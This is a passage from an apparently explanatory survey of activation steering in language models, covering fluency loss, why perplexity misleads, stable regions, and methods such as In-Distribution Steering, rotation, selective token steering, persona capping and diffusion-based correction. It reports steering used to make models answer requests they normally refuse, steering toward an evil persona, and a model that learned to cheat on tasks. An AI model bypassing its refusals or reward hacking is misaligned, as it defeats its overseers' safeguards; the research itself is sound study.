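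The table gives some of their results for the smaller model on English prompts, with each adjustable method at its best overall strength. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
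| RePS | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The size of the intended effect doesn't determine the loss of fluency. Difference-of-means steering had about a quarter of the effect of all-layer PSR but lost almost four times as much fluency. PSR also lost far more fluency when applied to only one layer. A single large push may take activations further from their natural range than many small ones, but Yang and colleagues did not measure that distance.

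Other studies also found that steering lowered output quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculated AxBench results using only answers that met a minimum standard for fluency and relevance. Once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, scores dropped sharply, and they dropped most for the methods with the strongest effects. At 1.7, every concept had at least one method that could not meet the standard.

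Steered text can become incoherent while still showing the intended behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a Gemma model steered to accept changes to itself. Asked whether it would mind adopting the style of a particular book, the model agreed fluently at a strength of 2. At a strength of 10 it still agreed, but rambled about a "book you want to hear what you're ready to tell me". The judge lowered the fluency score from 2 to 0 but still gave the behaviour +3, down from +5, on a scale from −5 to +5.

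Steering can be much stronger for some concepts than for others before the text suffers. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), a low strength was enough to produce Romance languages or safe answers. Chinese or unsafe answers required a high strength, but this did not harm fluency when the steering weakened as the text went on. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. In the smaller Gemma model, some vectors slightly raised scores on a general-knowledge test. The gain vanished or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain it.

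None of these sweeps measured distance from natural activations, so they cannot show whether the extra distance or the stronger concept makes the text worse. Yang and colleagues came closer to separating the two when they built steering vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-of-means steering at the same strength, the gain in concept score was almost unchanged at 0.31, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Something other than steering strength or concept gain must have caused the extra loss. For example, an English vector may push Korean activations further out of their natural range, or it may simply put English words into Korean sentences.

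### Why perplexity misleads

Many steering studies use perplexity to check that text remains fluent. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among four equally likely ones. Macocco and colleagues scored their passages with a separate model and found zero rank correlation between average perplexity and the judge's average fluency score across 48 combinations of model and method.

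In their examples, a passage that repeats "carrots are carrot" has a perplexity of 4.29 because the next word becomes obvious after a few repetitions. A sensible passage about carrots as a source of vitamin A scores slightly worse, at 5.15. The grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scores 50.31 because it is short and its last word is surprising. Fine-tuned models often scored poorly for good writing because they used richer vocabulary and more unusual images.

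Signs of damage can cancel out in average perplexity. *A Coin Flip Per Token* lists both higher perplexity and repetition as results of leaving the natural range, but repetition lowers perplexity. A steering method that produces some gibberish and some loops could therefore have a normal average. This mainly affects perplexity measured on a model's own output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how well a steered model predicts existing web text, so writing loops could not improve its score.

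A simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did much better, with a rank correlation with fluency of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It works because the steering methods in the study mostly failed by producing repetitive text. Macocco and colleagues warn that it may not detect subtler faults in better methods. A list of unrelated words would also score perfectly if none were repeated.

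In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues showed that even without steering, a language model tends to produce dull or looping text when software searches for the most probable continuation. Human writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns fairly low probability, so most chat software picks tokens partly at random.

This result counts against treating "probable under the original model" as a synonym for "good". It also shows that "in distribution" is ambiguous for outputs, since it can mean either that text is probable or that it resembles what the model usually writes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a real run will almost always contain around 60. Similarly, a looping passage can be more probable than any normal passage of the same length and still be unlike what the model usually writes. A test that only rejects improbable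 text will accept the loop. A better test would also reject overly predictable text, but it might still reject an original sentence for being surprising.

### Equal distances, unequal damage

Moving activations equally far in different directions tests whether distance causes the damage. Turner and colleagues added random vectors as large as their steering vectors to GPT-2-XL's activations, and the text barely changed. A random vector in a 1,600-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular concept's direction. On average, only about one-fortieth of its length lies along that direction, so it moves the activations very little toward or away from the concept.

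Using a different measure of distance probably would not make the simple version of the harm claim hold. A random vector spreads its length over all directions, including many along which natural activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance gives heavy weight to movement along those directions, so a random edit would often measure as further from the natural range than a steering vector of equal length.

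Steering along a meaningful direction doesn't always damage the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that some sparse-autoencoder features respond to a concept in the input but have little influence on the output. Steering with these features had no visible effect on the text.

Later experiments examined this tolerance more closely. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took activations A and B from the last token of two prompts, just after the first layer. They replaced A with a blend,

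A + t(B − A)

and increased t from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the model's final activation had moved. If the two prompts called for different continuations, the final activation at first hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". For most of the way, the model treated an artificial blend almost as if it were one of the two natural activations.

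The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, using models with up to seven billion weights. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened as training progressed. In untrained models the change was nearly linear, so models acquire this tolerance during training.

Stable regions suggest that damage may occur suddenly, when an activation crosses a boundary, while the validity factor of Xu and colleagues declines smoothly. These are compatible because different prompts may reach a boundary at different steering strengths, so the average over many prompts can decline smoothly even if each one fails abruptly.

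Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions at exactly equal distances. They rotated an activation a towards a chosen direction without changing its length. A rotation by an angle θ moves the activation by

2‖a‖ sin(θ/2)

whichever direction they choose. A turn of 30 degrees, for example, moves it by about half its own length. In a Gemma model with nine billion weights, small rotations at an early layer had little effect on later layers. At larger angles, directions for wealth and gender disturbed the later layers more than random directions did. Sensitivity varied enormously across the directions they tested, by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured it by KL divergence in the model's predictions.

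They also tested mixtures of two concept directions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of movement along the two directions. They assume that the disturbance becomes large when

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

crosses a threshold, where w₁ and w₂ reflect how sensitive the model is to each direction. If p is 2, a mixture is as disruptive as a pure concept direction once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. If p is larger, the model tolerates mixtures better. For wealth and gender p was 2.40, which means that an even mixture must go about 6% further to have the same effect. Random directions gave values close to 2. The difference was small but consistent, and values above 2 for concept directions also appeared in five other models.

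Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that models correct small errors while staying sensitive to meaningful changes. They also mention the possibility that later layers return activations to the manifold after small departures. Only larger departures would then damage the text, which is a more plausible version of the harm claim. Their experiments cannot test this version because they measured changes inside the model and in its predictions, not the quality of its text. A large change may produce different text that is equally good.

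These experiments rule out distance alone as the cause of damage, but random vectors also usually lack an intended effect. Steering vectors may do more harm because they strengthen a concept too much or move activations out of range along directions that later layers use.

### Resistance to steering

Steering seems to have almost no effect on some models. In the instruction-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, the concept was barely more present with steering than in unedited models. The steered models still followed the prompt, and their average fluency stayed close to the maximum score of 2. Among the base models, steering was less effective in larger ones.

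The steering hardly worked in these cases, so high fluency is not evidence that it was safe. The resistance is also not absolute, since Wu et al. and Yang et al. did steer instruction-tuned Gemma models after searching for the best strength. Instruction-tuned models may only need stronger steering, in which case a comparison at equal effect could show the usual loss of fluency.

An informal experiment in a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, points in that direction. It tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations for "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. At some steering strengths, the smaller models gave the wrong answer but could still solve simple programming problems. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.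 On two further questions, tested on the three smaller models, the range of usable strengths also narrowed as model size increased.

The evidence is thin, with one steering vector per question and only five programming problems to measure general ability. The author suspected that making a model state a specific falsehood is unusually hard, and that large models store facts in more places, so one vector cannot override them all. One commenter suggested that larger models may have more complicated manifolds, which steering in a straight line leaves sooner. Another reported that a different method, which steers with directions derived from the weights, showed no clear decline in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion weights.

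Stable regions are another possible explanation. If the boundaries between them are sharper in larger models, steering might do almost nothing until an activation crosses a boundary, and then change the output abruptly, so few steering strengths would work well. Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in most of the model families they examined, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that an older Gemma model did tolerate small changes, but they rotated activations instead of blending them, so the exception may depend on how researchers disturb the activations.

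## Experiments that limit the size of the edit

Most of the sweeps described so far applied one steering strength to every token. If text suffers because activations leave their natural range, stopping each edit before that happens should allow strong steering without the usual damage. Researchers have tried capping how far an activation moves, keeping its length fixed, editing fewer tokens, and capping how far it can go along one direction. These limits often weaken the steering too, so limited and unlimited edits must have the same steering effect for a comparison to show whether staying in range protects text quality.

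### How In-Distribution Steering chooses a strength

Vogels and colleagues built In-Distribution Steering (IDS), which picks a new steering strength for every token at every steered layer. They first sort prompts into a positive group, where the model already shows the desired behaviour, and a negative group, where it does not. The steering vector v for a layer is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last prompt token.

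They then compress the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep enough directions to account for 40% of the variance. In this smaller space, they measure distance from the centre of the positive group using Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its spread. They set the threshold ε at the 95th percentile of the positive group's own distances.

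At each token, IDS looks for the largest α that keeps the edited activation within ε of the centre. The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the condition has the form

aα² + bα + c ≤ 0

and the largest α that satisfies it is

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If b² − 4ac is negative, no steering strength brings the activation within the threshold. IDS then uses α = −b/2a, which brings the activation as close to the centre as steering along v can.

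Suppose v has length 1 and the current activation is at 0 along it. The positive group has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and the threshold is 2. The activation is also 0.6 off-centre in a perpendicular direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. That offset counts as 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and steering cannot change it, so the condition is

(α − 3)² + 1.2² ≤ 2²

The largest solution is α = 4.6. With an offset of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the perpendicular part alone contributes 2.4, which exceeds the threshold. No α stays within the threshold, so IDS uses the nearest point, α = 3.

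IDS also skips layers where the steering vector does not separate the two groups well. It uses each layer's vector as a classifier and steers the layer only if the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) is above 0.7.

Despite its name, IDS does not guarantee that edited activations stay in distribution. In the second example, the edited activation remains outside the threshold, at a distance of 2.4, and IDS steers anyway. In the first, it goes past the typical positive activation to the far edge of the range, because IDS applies the strongest permitted edit. IDS also cannot detect movement along the directions that PCA discards. Finally, the reference activations all come from the ends of prompts, but IDS also edits the tokens of the answer, where natural activations may differ.

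### What the constraint achieved

The experiments covered six instruction-tuned models with one to nine billion weights. The main comparison was with fixed steering at strengths of 1 and 1.5. The other rival was MERA, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025. MERA also adapts its strength to each token, but it aims for a set level λ along the steering vector:

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

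The rule raises any activation below the level to that level and leaves higher ones unchanged. It includes no check that the result is natural.

Vogels and colleagues scored steering by the net share of unwanted answers it corrected. If steering raises the share of answers with the desired behaviour from 40% to 70%, it has corrected half of the 60% that were unwanted and scores 0.5. A negative score gives the net share of desired answers that steering spoiled.

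On tasks that require a single-token answer, IDS had the best average rank for effect, 1.67 against 1.93 for MERA, but it did badly in some cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it reduced the number of correct answers from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by 49%, while fixed steering slightly improved the score.

The researchers also measured perplexity on the three tasks with longer answers. IDS again ranked first for effect, at 1.39, but only third for perplexity, at 2.72. Fixed steering at a strength of 1 ranked best for perplexity, at 2.06, and had lower average perplexity than IDS in all six models. But it had much less effect on two of the tasks, so its lower perplexity there may only reflect a weaker edit.

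The remaining task, getting models to answer requests they would normally refuse, allows a fairer comparison because fixed steering worked about as well as IDS in several models. Each cell gives the effect followed by perplexity.

| Model | IDS | Fixed, strength 1 | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 / 7.85 | 0.93 / 6.86 | 0.01 / 18.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 / 3.37 | 0.79 / 3.21 | 0.17 / 4.42 |
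| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.63 / 6.20 | 0.73 / 5.80 | −1.00 / 13.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 / 7.87 | 0.86 / 6.06 | 0.02 / 16.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.99 / 4.39 | 0.98 / 3.54 | 0.49 / 6.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 / 5.39 | 0.75 / 5.00 | −1.00 / 27.53 |

In four of the six models, fixed steering had at least as large an effect as IDS, to within 0.01, and lower perplexity. This counts against the claim that the constraint protects output quality. But on a task that rewarded short-sighted answers, IDS and fixed steering at 1.5 had the same effect on Gemma-2-2B, and IDS had lower perplexity (3.98 against 4.26). Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency in generated text, and two fixed strengths are too few to draw a trade-off curve.

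MERA's failure on the refusal task, where it produced broken text, looks like better evidence for IDS. The LLM judge counted broken or repetitive answers as refusals, so the failure also eliminated MERA's measured effect. Vogels and colleagues attribute the failure to excessive steering that accumulates from token to token and pushes activations out of distribution. On Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average steering strength on this task was 0.28, more than twice that of IDS.

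But MERA used the same average strength of 0.28 on the short-sightedness task, where its perplexity was 3.92, slightly better than IDS's. The two tasks use different steering vectors, so the same strength may move activations by different amounts. The test also put MERA at a disadvantage, because the researchers set λ using only a dataset of spam text messages, kept that value for every other task, and replaced the classifier-based direction in MERA's original design with a difference of means. A badly chosen λ could explain the collapse even if staying in distribution has no general advantage.

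Varying the threshold is a more direct test of the constraint. In Gemma-2-2B, a looser threshold slightly improved the steering effect across five datasets. This is unsurprising, because a looser threshold permits a larger α, but it shows that the constraint weakens steering somewhat. The researchers did not report how the text changed as they loosened the threshold, and that comparison is needed to support the claim that the constraint protects output quality.

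### Keeping the length of the activation

A simpler limit is to keep the activation's length, or norm, fixed. Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length, and later layers may handle unusual lengths badly. Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) and Spherical Steering (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) therefore rotate the activation towards the concept, which changes only its direction.

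Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether this is the right constraint. They define an activation's concept score γ as the cosine of its angle with the steering vector, so 0 means perpendicular and 1 means fully aligned. If v has length 1 and u is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to v, their general edit is

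h ← β‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here γ sets the direction, and β multiplies the original length. Spherical Steering is the case β = 1.

If an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to v and the target score is 0.7, rotation gives it 7 units along v and shrinks the perpendicular part from 10 to about 7.1. Addition reaches the same angle by adding 9.8 units along v, which leaves the perpendicular part at 10 but increases the activation's total length to 14. Rotation is the smaller edit, moving the activation 7.6 units rather than 9.8, but it removes more of whatever else the activation represented.

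The researchers compared six methods on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, steering for truthfulness, positive sentiment and lack of toxicity. The methods differ in whether they preserve the length of the activation vectors, and in whether they give every token the same concept score or match the target only on average. The researchers measured damage by how much steering raised perplexity on existing Wikipedia text.

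At high target scores, Spherical Steering damaged predictions far more than addition that reached the same angle. To isolate the effect of length, the table compares rotation at the original length with the same rotation plus a 20% increase in length. It gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and effect as the gain on the intended behaviour in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Effect, same length | Effect, 20% longer |
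|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

This is close to a comparison at equal effect, and at the two higher scores the larger edit does better in both respects. The extra length is somewhat unnatural. In the Llama and Qwen chat models with seven or eight billion weights, the standard deviation of activation length at generated tokens is 11% to 13% of the mean, so a 20% increase moves a typical token more than one and a half standard deviations from the mean. Keeping the length natural therefore does not protect quality under strong steering.

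The gap between 83.5 and 151.8 makes the finding look more important than it is in practice, because at both values the model has almost lost its ability to predict ordinary text. At a score of 0.3, which gave nearly the full effect with much less damage to prediction, length made hardly any difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the concept alongside the other information the model needs. In the example above, a 20% increase in length raises the perpendicular part from 7.1 to 8.6, closer to its natural 10. By that measure the longer activation is more natural, so the result is evidence against keeping the length natural but not necessarily against staying in distribution. Normalization is another possible explanation. It gives the next layer the same input at either length, but what later layers add is smaller relative to a longer activation,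 so errors in those layers would do less harm.

Keeping the activation's length also doesn't explain the differences among the other methods. Rescaling an activation to its original length after ordinary addition changed little. Rotating every token's activation by the same angle also kept the length but raised perplexity much more at high average concept scores.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the harm claim. Aparin and Gaintseva turned only the perpendicular part of the activation, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), while holding the concept score and the length fixed. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average. The rise was 15% to 21% for turns towards random directions and 32% to 43% for turns towards directions of high natural variation.

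Turns of equal size therefore did unequal damage, even though neither kind strengthened the concept. Mahalanobis distance would tend to rate the more harmful turns as the smaller departures, which is a problem for using it to predict damage. Each kind of direction had only two test cases, so the result is suggestive at best.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also keeps the length fixed, but uses the statistics of natural activations to estimate which directions are most harmful to disturb. Its method, COAST, fixes how closely the activation must align with the concept, then finds the least disruptive edit that reaches that alignment. This prevents the method from appearing less disruptive simply because it steers less. The paper reports a better trade-off between effect and retained ability. However, edits with equal alignment can still affect behaviour differently.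 In the table above, two edits with the same concept score of 0.7 differed in effect by more than a percentage point.

### Editing only the tokens that need it

Another way to limit an edit is to leave most tokens alone. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

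For each trait they trained a simple classifier to separate activations from good and bad answers. The classifier supplies both a steering direction and a boundary m along it. Two of their methods edit a token only if its projection onto the direction, its position along that direction, falls below m. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves such a token to a fixed target beyond the average good answer. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves a token with projection ρ by

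2α(m − ρ)

so at α = 1 it lands as far above the boundary as it was below. Tokens just under the boundary hardly move. The comparison method adds the same vector to every token.

The table gives the results for Llama at each method's chosen strength. An LLM judge scored traits and coherence out of 100. The last column is MMLU accuracy, which was 82.2% without steering.

| Trait and method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
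|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, every token | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty, target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty, mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion, every token | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion, target | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion, mirror | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The mirror method preserved ability best, but it also had the weakest effect on Llama. For honesty, the fairest comparison is between the target method and steering every token, and the target method scored slightly lower on both coherence and MMLU. For compassion, its effect was three points smaller than that of steering every token, but its coherence was four points higher. On Qwen, both selective methods restored more compassion than steering every token did (77 and 78, against 71) with the same coherence of 95, but they restored much less honesty.

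Herbster and colleagues chose each strength to maximize the trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a good system prompt. This sets a minimum for quality and lets the effect vary, unlike a comparison at equal effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter version of this approach, looking for the largest gain in behaviour within an explicit limit on lost ability, then freezing the settings before testing them on new questions. Either approach can give a fair comparison if the same limit applies to every method. However, a minimum for coherence alone did not prevent the large losses on MMLU.

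These methods limit which tokens change but don't keep the changed tokens in a natural range. The target method worked best with a target 24 to 36 standard deviations beyond the average good answer. That figure exaggerates how unusual an edited token is, because the standard deviations describe averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. Even so, the method is much less strict than a rule like that of IDS, which stops at the 95th percentile.

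Output from the edited Llama model nonetheless moved closer to normal. For both selective methods, an unsteered model with the good system prompt assigned the text the highest probability when the edit was near its best strength. An edit can therefore push activations far along one direction and still make the output more in-distribution.

Selective steering showed a clearer advantage in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, steering every token made Llama increasingly repetitive and less coherent, while the selective methods preserved coherence. Llama repeated itself least with the mirror method. All three methods restored compassion, but the mirror method had a smaller effect in the single-turn test, so weaker steering could explain part of its advantage.

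The target method lost 16 points on MMLU because it made large edits to tokens that didn't need them. In Llama, many tokens in ordinary questions fell below the honesty boundary. The method's classifier had been trained on honest and dishonest answers but no neutral text.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make a related objection to MERA, which treats the target behaviour as the only material worth protecting. They train a separate classifier to distinguish unwanted text from a control set of text that steering should leave alone. Its output g, between 0 and 1, then blends the original activation with the steered one:

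h ← (1 − g)h + g × (steered h)

Adding this gate to existing steering methods reportedly gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful. This benefit is easy to explain without a manifold, because the gate mainly prevents unnecessary edits. MMLU scores under selective steering are limited as evidence for the same reason. They can improve because the method leaves harmless questions unedited, even if the tokens it does edit end up in very unnatural states.

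### Random tokens and fluency guards

*A Coin Flip Per Token* drops the classifier and steers each token with probability p. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Changing emotional tone required steering more tokens. In Llama, steering 70% of tokens achieved over three quarters of the full effect. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering half the tokens made text less than half as fearful as steering 90% did.

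Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens. In the Gemma model, steering half the tokens reduced toxicity by 0.237 and steering 90% reduced it by 0.263, so much of the extra steering had little effect on this task. This is roughly a comparison at equal effect. However, the researchers kept α fixed as p changed, and they found that a lower p works best with a higher α, which increases the displacement of the steered tokens.

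All of these runs also used three "guards" meant to keep the model fluent. The first restores the activation's original length after steering. The second clamps the activation's projection onto the steering vector to a fixed range. The third is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

The researchers tested the three guards by switching them all on and off together on part of the Gemma toxicity task. Turning them on lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The researchers concluded that the guards keep generation "on the natural manifold".

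The test cannot establish that. The repetition penalty acts when the software picks the next token, after the model has finished computing, so it does nothing to keep the current activation natural. But it directly reduces one of the measured outcomes. The other two guards are more likely to have caused the fall in perplexity, because penalizing easy repetition usually makes text less predictable. Measuring how much each guard contributed would require switching them on one at a time.

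The paper also states that the steering effect was identical in both conditions, yet it doesn't report toxicity scores with the guards on and off. Both conditions used the same vector and strength, but rescaling and clamping change the resulting edit, and clamping can make it smaller. The guarded edit may simply have been weaker.

### Holding a persona in its usual range

The remaining method starts from the model's ordinary behaviour. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but these models can also play other characters and sometimes drift into one during long conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

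Each model played 275 roles, among them an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which the model took on that role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model's default persona minus the average across the roles it fully adopted. It closely follows the direction along which the roles differ most, with characters such as a consultant near one end and a ghost or bard near the other.

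Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Movement away from the assistant end predicted harmful or bizarre replies. The models drifted this way without any edit, and some of their replies were dangerous, so a useful limit must keep the model within a narrower range than "anything the model might normally do".

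The proposed limit is activation capping. Although the name suggests a ceiling, it sets a minimum τ along the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1,

h ← h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

The method raises any projection below a minimum, τ, to that minimum. If τ is 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5 and a projection of 8 does not change. MERA uses the same kind of rule, but here the minimum is based on the model's usual behaviour. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that, for Qwen, τ is the 25th percentile of projections in a calibration set and the method acts on layers 46 to 53. A quarter of the calibration projections fall below that minimum, so the method also changes many unremarkable activations.

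Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful and bizarre replies rarer, including when users tried to talk a model into a harmful persona, without reducing the models' capabilities. They compared capped models with unedited ones, so the result doesn't show whether the natural threshold is what preserved those capabilities. Capping leaves most activations unchanged in ordinary conversations, so it would preserve most abilities even if the activations it did change became unnatural. A test of the threshold would compare capping with a constant push towards the assistant that prevents as many harmful replies.

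The threshold also controls the strength of the edit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applied minimums, maximums and ordinary addition to the reasoning of a model that had learned to cheat on tasks. Stricter thresholds had a stronger effect but changed more of the model's reasoning. Choosing a threshold for its results therefore resembles tuning α. Lu and colleagues chose theirs this way when they sought the best balance of safety and capability.

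The usual range of activations depends on the text used to measure it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages* found that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in another language lie below the English minimum, capping will raise them even when the model is behaving as it should.

Activations can also look normal along the Assistant Axis, the one direction being measured, while the model's behaviour remains abnormal. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how the manner of Qwen 3 32B changes over long coding sessions. Adding a vector along the axis at layer 32 steadily moved the activations back towards the assistant's usual position, but the judge's score for the model's behaviour did not recover. This doesn't contradict the results of Lu and colleagues, because the experiment added a constant vector at one layer rather than capping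 activations at several later ones.

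## Experiments that keep edited activations on the natural geometry

In-Distribution Steering, fixed lengths and activation capping all describe the natural range with a few numbers, such as an average, a spread or a minimum along one direction. If natural activations lie near a curved surface, an edited activation can stay within these limits and still be somewhere natural activations never occur. Several groups have therefore tried to learn the shape of the surface, so they can steer along it or return edited activations to it.

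### How a straight edit leaves a curved surface

If two points are 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between them touches the circle only at its ends. Its midpoint is 0.5 from both the centre and the nearest point on the circle.

Steering usually adds a vector to an activation, which has a similar effect. A step of length s along the tangent from a point on the circle ends √(1 + s²) from the centre. A step of 0.1 ends only 0.005 outside the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. For small steps the gap is about s²/2, which would explain why weak steering often does little harm. Averaging also produces points off the surface, because the average of several points on an arc lies inside the arc. A difference-of-means vector may therefore connect two such points.

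It is harder to establish how much real activations curve. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to model the surface the activations lie on. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they then divided the length of the shortest path along the surface by the straight-line distance. For the circle above, this ratio is 1.21, because the arc is 2.09 long and the straight line 1.73. In the experiment, many ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts such as power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

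Curvature may not fully explain the ratio. The method lengthens paths through regions where the trained networks disagree, so sparse data can also raise the ratio. It also compares a length measured in activation space with a straight line between compressed versions of the activations. Unless the two have the same scale, even a flat surface can give a ratio other than 1.

### The Generative Latent Prior

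Luo and colleagues made the most general attempt to learn the natural range. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, but it produces activations instead of pictures. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training, they mixed each real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

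At t = 0 the mixture is the real activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. The method generates a new activation by starting from pure noise and following the predictions backwards in small steps. It doesn't require natural activations to form a flat or bell-shaped cloud.

For the Llama model with one billion weights, activations from the best GLP had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, much closer to the 0.22 between real samples than to the sparse autoencoder's 1.99, even though the autoencoder started from real activations. This GLP had 3.3 billion weights, about three times as many as the Llama model. The fit was worse for the Llama model with eight billion weights, where a GLP's distance was 5.93, closer to the autoencoder's 6.91 than to the 2.60 between real samples.

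In another test, Luo and colleagues replaced a model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much worse it predicted web text. They mixed each activation with noise at t = 0.5 and used the GLP to remove the noise. This raised the eight-billion-weight model's prediction loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5% with the GLP and 22% with the autoencoder. The GLP therefore does some damage itself, since the original activations were natural.

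The same procedure can correct a steered activation:

1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Rescale the result and mix it with an equal amount of noise.
3. Remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps.
4. Restore the original scale and pass the activation to the next layer.

Image editors use the same method to turn a crude collage into a realistic picture. The noise hides unnatural details, and the diffusion model replaces them with natural ones. More noise allows a larger correction but also erases more of the original. In an activation, that includes information the language model needs to continue the text.

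The effect of the correction can be calculated exactly if natural activations follow a bell curve. Suppose they have a standard deviation of s along some direction, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A perfectly trained GLP would then multiply a displacement from the average along that direction by

s / √(1 + s²)

plus some random variation. A displacement of 6 becomes 5.7 if s is 3, 4.2 if s is 1 and 0.6 if s is 0.1. The correction thus removes most movement along directions in which natural activations hardly vary and keeps most movement along directions in which they vary a lot. It also weakens the intended push unless natural activations vary widely along the concept direction.

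### What the correction achieved

In the largest test, Luo and colleagues steered the eight-billion-parameter base model with 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder directions, each at ten strengths, with and without the correction. An LLM judge scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. At the same fluency, the corrected text expressed the concept more strongly. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for the determination of the method", but with the correction it wrote an ordinary sentence about official testing methods.

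The correction also improved the trade-off for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) in the instruction-tuned model, although the GLP was trained only on the base model's activations. Because one persona was evil, the correction can also make harmful text more fluent. The trade-off improved again when the base model was steered towards either positive or negative sentiment. That test measured fluency by the probability the same language model assigned to the text, which favours repetition. At matching scores, the uncorrected model wrote "I was a very good student" three times in a row, while the corrected one began a story.

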